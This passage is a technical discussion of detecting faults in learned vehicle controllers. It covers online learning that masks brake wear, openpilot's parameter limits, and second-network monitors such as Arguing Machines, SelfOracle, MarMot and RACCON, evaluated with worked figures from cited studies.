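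A better remedy is to break the correlation in the training data. A blocked outlet on the lower tank is a fault of the whole system, but the upper tank still works normally, so recordings of the blockage can serve as fault-free data for a model of the upper tank. Similarly, engineers could record the motorway car with a deliberately biased accelerometer and use those recordings to train the network for comparing command and speed. The network would then learn not to rely on the accelerometer. This gives up part of the original advantage, because engineers again need recordings of faults, though not of the fault the residual is meant to detect.

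### Faults in the training data

A learned model reproduces whatever is in its training data, including faults that nobody noticed. The supposedly healthy Prius in van der Ploeg's tests had a steering offset of about 0.34°. His physical model revealed it because, in the model's equations, a car with straight wheels drives straight on a level road. A network trained only on recordings of that Prius would have learned the offset as normal. Adding a learned correction like AVMON's to a physical model could also hide the offset, by cancelling it along with the model's own errors.

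When only part of the training data contains a fault, the model averages faulty and healthy behavior. Suppose a quarter of the braking recordings come from cars with the weak brake, which delivers 60% of the command. A least-squares fit would then predict 90% of the command. At a command of −2 m/s², the weak brake's residual would shrink from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s², and a healthy car would brake 0.2 m/s² harder than predicted.

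A network that also predicts its own variance would do worse. The mixture of healthy and faulty cars has a standard deviation of about 0.35 m/s². This puts Mohammadi and colleagues' alarm limit at 0.9 m/s², which the weak brake's residual no longer reaches.

Engineers can reduce the risk by inspecting each car before recording and by using data from many cars, so that one undetected fault has little influence. They then have to include the differences between the cars in the model's inputs, or those differences will widen the limits. Zabihi proposes a version of this for the sensor that measures acceleration and yaw rate. The method includes the vehicle's physical parameters in the comparison so that it can use recordings from other vehicles. So far the evidence comes from simulations with six vehicle models.

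### A model that keeps learning

Khorasgani and colleagues list automatic retraining as an advantage of learned models because it keeps the model up to date as the system changes. Zabihi's system also adds new examples when the car encounters new conditions. But a model that adapts to worn tyres can also adapt to a failing brake, and the comparison could then miss the fault.

Suppose the model learns the brake's gain K, the share of the commanded deceleration that the car delivers. The estimate K̂ moves towards recent measurements at the rate

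dK̂/dt = (K − K̂) / τ,

where τ is the model's memory. With τ = 0.5 hours, the influence of old data falls to 37% after half an hour. If the brake loses one percentage point of its original strength every hour, the estimate settles into following it with a constant delay of half an hour. The error is therefore

1% per hour × 0.5 hours = 0.5%.

This error stays the same however weak the brake becomes. After 40 hours of driving, the brake delivers 60% of the commanded deceleration and the model predicts 60.5%. At a command of −2 m/s², the difference is 0.01 m/s², which would shift the innovation in the earlier Kalman filter by a tenth of a standard deviation. Yet an emergency stop would take two-thirds more distance than with a healthy brake.

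A longer memory makes the error larger but doesn't solve the problem. With τ = 10 hours the error is 10%, or 0.2 m/s² at the same command, about what 200 kg of extra load would cause. The model would also take much longer to adapt to such a load.

Sudden faults are easier to detect, but only until the model adapts to them. If the brake drops from 100% to 60% at once, the innovation at −2 m/s² is eight standard deviations at first. After half an hour of learning, the model's estimate of the brake is about 75%, and the innovation has fallen to three standard deviations. An alarm with a limit of five would already have stopped, although the brake is still at 60%. Once the alarm starts, the program should therefore stop learning and keep the alarm active until a mechanic has checked the car.

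To catch slow faults, the program can check the learned value itself against fixed limits. With an alarm limit of 80% for K̂, it will raise the alarm after 20.5 hours, when the brake's true strength is 79.5%. The limit has to allow for healthy variation, because an extra 200 kg alone lowers the gain to about 89%. Kontar and Ahn's method, which estimates a car's gain and lag while it drives, would provide suitable values to check.

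openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program from the company comma.ai, combines online learning with fixed limits for steering. Its code in 2024 used a Kalman filter with a bicycle model to estimate three things: the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel turns for each degree at the front wheels), a factor for tyre stiffness, and the offset of the steering angle. It marked the estimates as invalid if the ratio was less than half or more than twice the standard value for the car, if the stiffness factor was below 0.2 or above 5, or if the offset exceeded 10° at the steering wheel.

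These limits are wide, probably because they are mainly meant to keep implausible values out of the steering calculations. With a steering ratio of 15, an offset of 10° at the steering wheel is about 0.7° at the front wheels, twice the offset of van der Ploeg's Prius. A 20% loss of steering response would look like a 25% higher steering ratio, which is also well within the limits. To diagnose faults of that size, a program would need narrower limits based on how much these values vary among cars of the same model without faults.

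## Can a second learned model judge the first one's driving?

A car-following formula uses only three inputs, and good driving depends on far more than those. Since nobody has a formula for the rest, some researchers train a second network on the driving task and treat its disagreement with the first as a residual:

r = u₁ − u₂.

Here u₁ is the command from the first network, which controls the car, and u₂ is the command the second network would have given. In the motorway emergency, the leader brakes at 3 m/s² and the first network commands zero acceleration. If the second network commands −3 m/s², the residual is 3 m/s². If the leader is only slowing in an exit lane, a second network with a camera may recognize this and also command zero, avoiding the false alarm that the car-following formulas gave.

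Instead of a command, the second network can predict the path the car should take or what the camera should see.

### A second opinion on Autopilot

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, treating it as a black box. A second network predicted the steering angle from video of the road ahead, including changes over the past second. Its training data came from 420 hours of driving in 16 cars with Autopilot switched on.

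The detector limited both steering angles to ±10°, scaled them to between −1 and 1, and added up the differences over 30 video frames, or one second. A sum above 10, or an average difference of about 3.3°, counted as a disagreement. If these are steering-wheel angles and the steering ratio is 15, the front wheels differ by 0.22°, which is close to the offset van der Ploeg injected into the Prius.

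Fridman and colleagues tested the detector using 6,500 disengagements, in which the driver took over or Autopilot gave up control. Half of the one-second test windows fell between five seconds before a disengagement and one second after it, and the rest came from other driving. The detector classified 90.4% of the windows correctly.

On the road, windows near a disengagement are much rarer than windows of ordinary driving. If all the disengagements come from the 420 hours, there were about 15 an hour, and the periods around them made up 2.6% of the driving. With an error rate of 9.6% for both kinds of window, the detector would correctly flag 84 seconds an hour near a disengagement and wrongly flag about 340 seconds an hour of ordinary driving.

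Takeovers are also an imperfect measure of error. Fridman and colleagues count every disengagement as a situation that a person would have handled better, but a driver may take over just to leave the motorway. A driver may also overlook a real mistake, which they would then count as normal driving. Some of the detector's success may come from the drivers' steering. The last second of each test period falls after the takeover, and a driver may start turning the wheel shortly before it. The measured angle is then the driver's, so a disagreement with the second network is not evidence about Autopilot.

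The second network learned from Autopilot's own steering, so it predicts roughly what Autopilot usually does. If Autopilot regularly drifted towards exit ramps, the network would learn to drift as well. Fitting a car-following formula to the controller it is supposed to check has the same weakness.

### When both networks make the same mistake

Suppose each network makes a wrong decision in 1% of situations. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of situations. If the networks share half their errors, both are wrong in at least 0.5% of situations, fifty times as often. The comparison then misses half of the first network's errors, no matter how sensitive the alarm limit is.

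Half may be a realistic figure for similar networks. Fridman and colleagues also compared two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on 50,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. ResNet mislabeled 25.2% of the photographs and VGG 29.0%, and they disagreed on 23.3%. If a person corrected every disagreement, 10.7% of the photographs, or 42% of ResNet's errors, would still have the wrong label because both networks had chosen the same one. If their errors were independent, both networks would be wrong on only 7.3% of the photographs, and they would seldom choose the same wrong label because there are a thousand labels to choose from.

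Fridman and colleagues emphasize the other 58%. They find it surprising that two networks with similar designs, trained on the same photographs, fail so differently. The comparison found errors much more efficiently than chance, since checking the same number of randomly chosen photographs would have left an error rate of 19.3%. But a car can't count on a person to correct every disagreement in time, and the comparison wouldn't reveal the errors that the two networks share.

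In the motorway car, the first network failed to respond to the braking vehicle ahead because its training data contained few such situations. A second network trained on the same recordings would have equally few examples to learn from, and starting its training from different random values would not add any. Recordings from other drivers or a different simulator might, as might a different kind of sensor, but both networks could still handle the same rare situation badly.

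### When both networks are right

Two networks can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. In the ImageNet test, ResNet was wrong in 62% of the disagreements. Under a looser rule, which counts a network as correct if the right label is among its five best guesses, the figure was only 22%. Disagreement is weaker evidence of a mistake when more answers count as correct, and driving usually allows many correct actions.

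For example, suppose debris lies in the middle of a wide lane, and half of the drivers in the training data steer 5° to the left of it and half 5° to the right. Fridman and colleagues trained their network to minimize the average squared error in the steering angle, so the best prediction here is the average, 0°, which leads straight into the debris. A car that avoids the debris on either side differs from the prediction by 5°, more than the 3.3° limit, while a car that drives into it matches the prediction exactly. A model that predicts several possible manoeuvres, each with a probability, would avoid this particular problem.

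Comparing paths instead of commands avoids flagging some harmless disagreements. Suppose one driver slows down at 0.5 m/s² for four seconds, while another waits two seconds and then slows down at 1 m/s² for two. Their commands differ by 0.5 m/s² throughout, but they end up at the same speed and only 2 m apart, which is within a 3 m limit on position difference. In the emergency, a network that does nothing would exceed this limit 1.4 s after a reference driver started braking at 3 m/s². The comparison could be faster if both networks reported their planned paths in advance, but a camera-to-command network may not plan a path at all.

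### Checking the image instead of the command

A monitor can check whether the camera image resembles those in the training data, without judging which command is right. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) describes a program called SelfOracle that does this. SelfOracle reconstructs each image with an autoencoder, the kind of network Gunter and colleagues used on speed data. The residual is the average squared difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. It should be small for familiar scenes and larger for unfamiliar ones, such as heavy rain at night.

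SelfOracle averages this error over several images so that a single odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm. To set the alarm limit, it fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the errors in normal driving. The designer then picks a false-alarm rate, which determines the limit.

Stocco and Calzana tested the program in a driving simulator with three tracks and three steering networks. Each network drove each track in normal conditions and in seven others, including darkness, rain, snow and fog, for a total of 72 simulations. The recordings contain 765 failures, meaning collisions and departures from the road. An alarm counted as a success only if it came at least four seconds before the failure. Only 526 of the failures were far enough from an earlier one for this test.

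| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, unusual conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

These figures are for the version that predicted the most failures at the 5% setting. The false-alarm rates are per window of about three seconds, so 4.6% means about 55 false alarms an hour and 0.2% means about two. The normal test drives used the same tracks and conditions as the training data, which probably lowered the false-alarm rates.

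At the 5% setting, only 28% of the alarms in unusual conditions preceded a failure. Some of the others may still have been useful, because a warning in thick fog is reasonable even if the car stays on the road. The program worked almost as well six seconds before a failure as it did closer to it. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because they made the weather worsen gradually, so an image from several seconds before a failure already showed signs of the bad weather.

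The residual depends only on the image, so it would be the same whichever network was driving. In the motorway emergency on a clear day, the camera records a car with its brake lights on, an ordinary sight. The autoencoder may reconstruct that image well, and SelfOracle would then raise no alarm even though the driving network does not respond.

### A comparison on a small rover

Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023), in *MARMOT*, tested SelfOracle against other monitors, both in the same kind of simulator and on a small camera-guided rover that followed tape on a laboratory floor. Their own monitor, MarMot, needs no second network. It runs the driving network again on an altered copy of the image and checks that the output changes as it should. If the copy is a mirror image, a command of 2° to the left should become 2° to the right, so the residual is

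r = |s + s_mirror|,

where s is the steering angle for the original image and s_mirror the angle for the copy. Other versions make the copy darker, blurred or noisy, or change its contrast, and expect the same command as before.

Another monitor in the test used ten driving networks with different starting values and measured how much their steering commands varied. The table shows the share of failures each monitor detected, with both figures where the results differed between the two rover circuits.

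| Monitor | Rover, altered images | Rover, faulty network | Simulator, bad weather | Simulator, faulty network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MarMot, mirror image | 35% and 65% | 100% | 54% | 43% |
| SelfOracle | 9% and 10% | 0% | 100% | 79% |
| Ten driving networks | 31% and 37% | 53% and 33% | 26% | 22% |

SelfOracle detected every failure in the simulator's bad weather, but on the rover it detected only about a tenth of the failures caused by altered images. The alarm limits may explain part of the difference. On the rover, Ayerdi and colleagues set each limit 10% above the highest value in seven normal laps of a circuit that was not in the training data. An autoencoder that reconstructs an unfamiliar circuit badly gets a high limit and then misses other changes.

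Ayerdi and colleagues trained all ten networks with the same fault, which was either mislabelled training data, noise added to the data or a bad learning rate. On the rover, disagreement among the networks revealed only about half of the resulting failures on one circuit and a third on the other. In the simulator, it revealed fewer than a quarter. If the other nine networks had learned from correct data, they would probably have disagreed with the faulty one more often.

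MarMot's best version depended on the test. Checking the mirror image found faulty networks most reliably on the rover, but in the simulator, changing the contrast found 88% of those failures, twice as many as mirroring did. A designer would have to choose a version before knowing which fault will occur.

The mirror check also raised alarms about problems that did no harm. When the rover completed its laps despite mildly altered images, the check raised an alarm in 50% of cases on one circuit and 8% on the other. When the rover completed its laps with a slightly faulty network, the figures were 53% and 23%.

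Ayerdi and colleagues acknowledge that a network can pass such a check and still be wrong. In the motorway emergency, the mirror image shows the same braking car and requires the same acceleration. If the network commands zero acceleration for both images, the residual is zero even though both commands are wrong.

### Predicting a following car's response

*Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Boddupalli, Rao and Ray, 2022) describes RACCON, a system that uses a second model to detect false radio messages about the leader's acceleration in cooperative cruise control. A network trained on normal traffic predicts the follower's acceleration command, and RACCON raises an alarm if the controller's actual command differs from the prediction by more than a set limit.

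For training and testing, they recorded about 15 minutes of driving in each of 24 simulated environments, one for each combination of three road types, four kinds of weather, and day or night. The leader's motion came from these recordings, and the follower's came from a known control law much like the linear ACC law.

In one test, an attacker falsified about a quarter of the messages. With limits between 0.1 and 0.2 m/s², RACCON caught nearly all the false messages, but only 25% to 35% of its alarms were correct. Flagging every message would have caught all of them, with about 25% of alarms correct. Even when 35% of its alarms were correct, RACCON must have flagged about 70% of all messages. Perhaps the false messages had already disturbed the gap so much that the car's response to genuine ones looked unusual too.

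Part of the problem may be that the network predicts from the same inputs as the controller, including the radioed acceleration. If the network had learned the control law perfectly, it would respond to a false message exactly as the controller does, and the residual would always be zero. RACCON can detect the attack only because the network is inaccurate for combinations of inputs that do not occur in normal traffic.

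Radar could provide a more direct check because it measures the actual changes in the leader's speed. Boddupalli and colleagues argue that simple rules of motion would miss small deviations whose meaning depends on the situation. An acceleration of 2 m/s² at 50 mph, for example, may be normal on a clear highway but suspicious in a city. This is a reason to learn which messages are plausible, although a plausible message can still be false.

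RACCON can tolerate many false alarms because it responds to them mildly. It discards the radioed value, estimates the leader's acceleration from radar, and recalculates the command. Another network computes a command from sensor data alone, and a safety check selects one of the two commands or falls back on ordinary cruise control. In the simulated attacks designed to cause a collision, the time gap stayed between 0.55 and 0.75 s, close to the intended 0.55 s. Switching to ordinary cruise control at every alarm also prevented collisions, but the time gap was above 0.75 s for more than 40% of the attack.

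### Letting the second network take over

A bolder response is to let the second network drive. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested this in simulations of openpilot. They imitated the effect of printed patches that mislead openpilot's camera software, making the vehicle ahead seem 10 to 38 m farther away than it was, the road seem to curve differently, or both. Without any countermeasure, every run ended in an accident.

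The second model was a small recurrent network that predicted the accelerator and steering commands. It added up the differences between its commands and openpilot's, as the CUSUM test does. When the sum crossed a limit, the network took control until the two sets of commands agreed again.

However, Chen, Xiao and colleagues gave the second model the correct distance and lane position, as if from a separate sensor that the attack had not affected. The disagreement therefore came mostly from different inputs rather than from different judgements about how to drive. A car with such a sensor could compare the two distance readings directly and detect an error of 10 m without predicting any commands.

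| Countermeasure used alone | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second network | 33% | 40% | 23% |
| Driver who reacts after 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Emergency braking, same camera data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency braking, separate sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |

When the distance was wrong, the second network reduced collisions with the car ahead from 83% of runs to 2%, but the share of runs in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 18% to 66%. The network detected a real problem but then steered badly, so detecting the problem did not make it the better driver.

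For the distance error, an independent sensor mattered more than a sophisticated second model. Emergency braking with a separate sensor did much better, although it only divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed and brakes if the result, the time to collision, is too short. In the motorway emergency, it would start braking after about 1.7 s, early enough to avoid the crash. When it used openpilot's erroneous camera data instead, it prevented only 19% of accidents.

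Openpilot also made mistakes without any attack. When the vehicle ahead was travelling at 30 mph and suddenly braked to a stop, openpilot crashed in 10 of 20 runs. A second network trained to reproduce openpilot's commands might well have produced the same commands until the impact.

### What to do with a disagreement

The case for a second network is strongest when nobody has to decide immediately which network is right. At the rates calculated above, Fridman and colleagues' detector would flag about 12% of the driving time, including 90% of the seconds around a disengagement. Engineers who reviewed only the flagged seconds would find these situations nearly eight times as often as in a random sample. They could then work out what happened and, as Fridman and colleagues suggest, add the difficult cases to the training data. A false alarm would add a few seconds of viewing time.

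Comparing the controller with a second learned model also covers situations that the other residuals miss. Unlike a car-following formula, a second network can react to an exit lane, a merging car or faded lane markings, though it sometimes reacts wrongly.

Warning the driver is harder because there is less time. Fridman and colleagues built their detector into a Tesla Model S. It displayed a disagreement within 0.2 s of the camera image, and they report that it seemed to work reliably in a rush-hour demonstration. Suppose that in the motorway emergency the second network recognizes the danger, the detector needs one second of disagreement, and the driver takes another 2.5 s to react. By then the gap has shrunk to 19 m, and the driver has to brake at 5.9 m/s². This is possible on a dry road, but a driver who has seen hundreds of false warnings that hour may not react at all.

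The car could also slow down while the driver works out what is happening. If it braked at 2 m/s² as soon as the detector raised the alarm, and the brakes responded at once, the driver would then need to brake at only 3.3 m/s² to avoid the collision. But each false alarm would slow the car by 5 m/s in those 2.5 s, which is a hazard for the traffic behind. Slowing at 0.5 m/s² would be safer when the alarm is false, though it would help less in an emergency.
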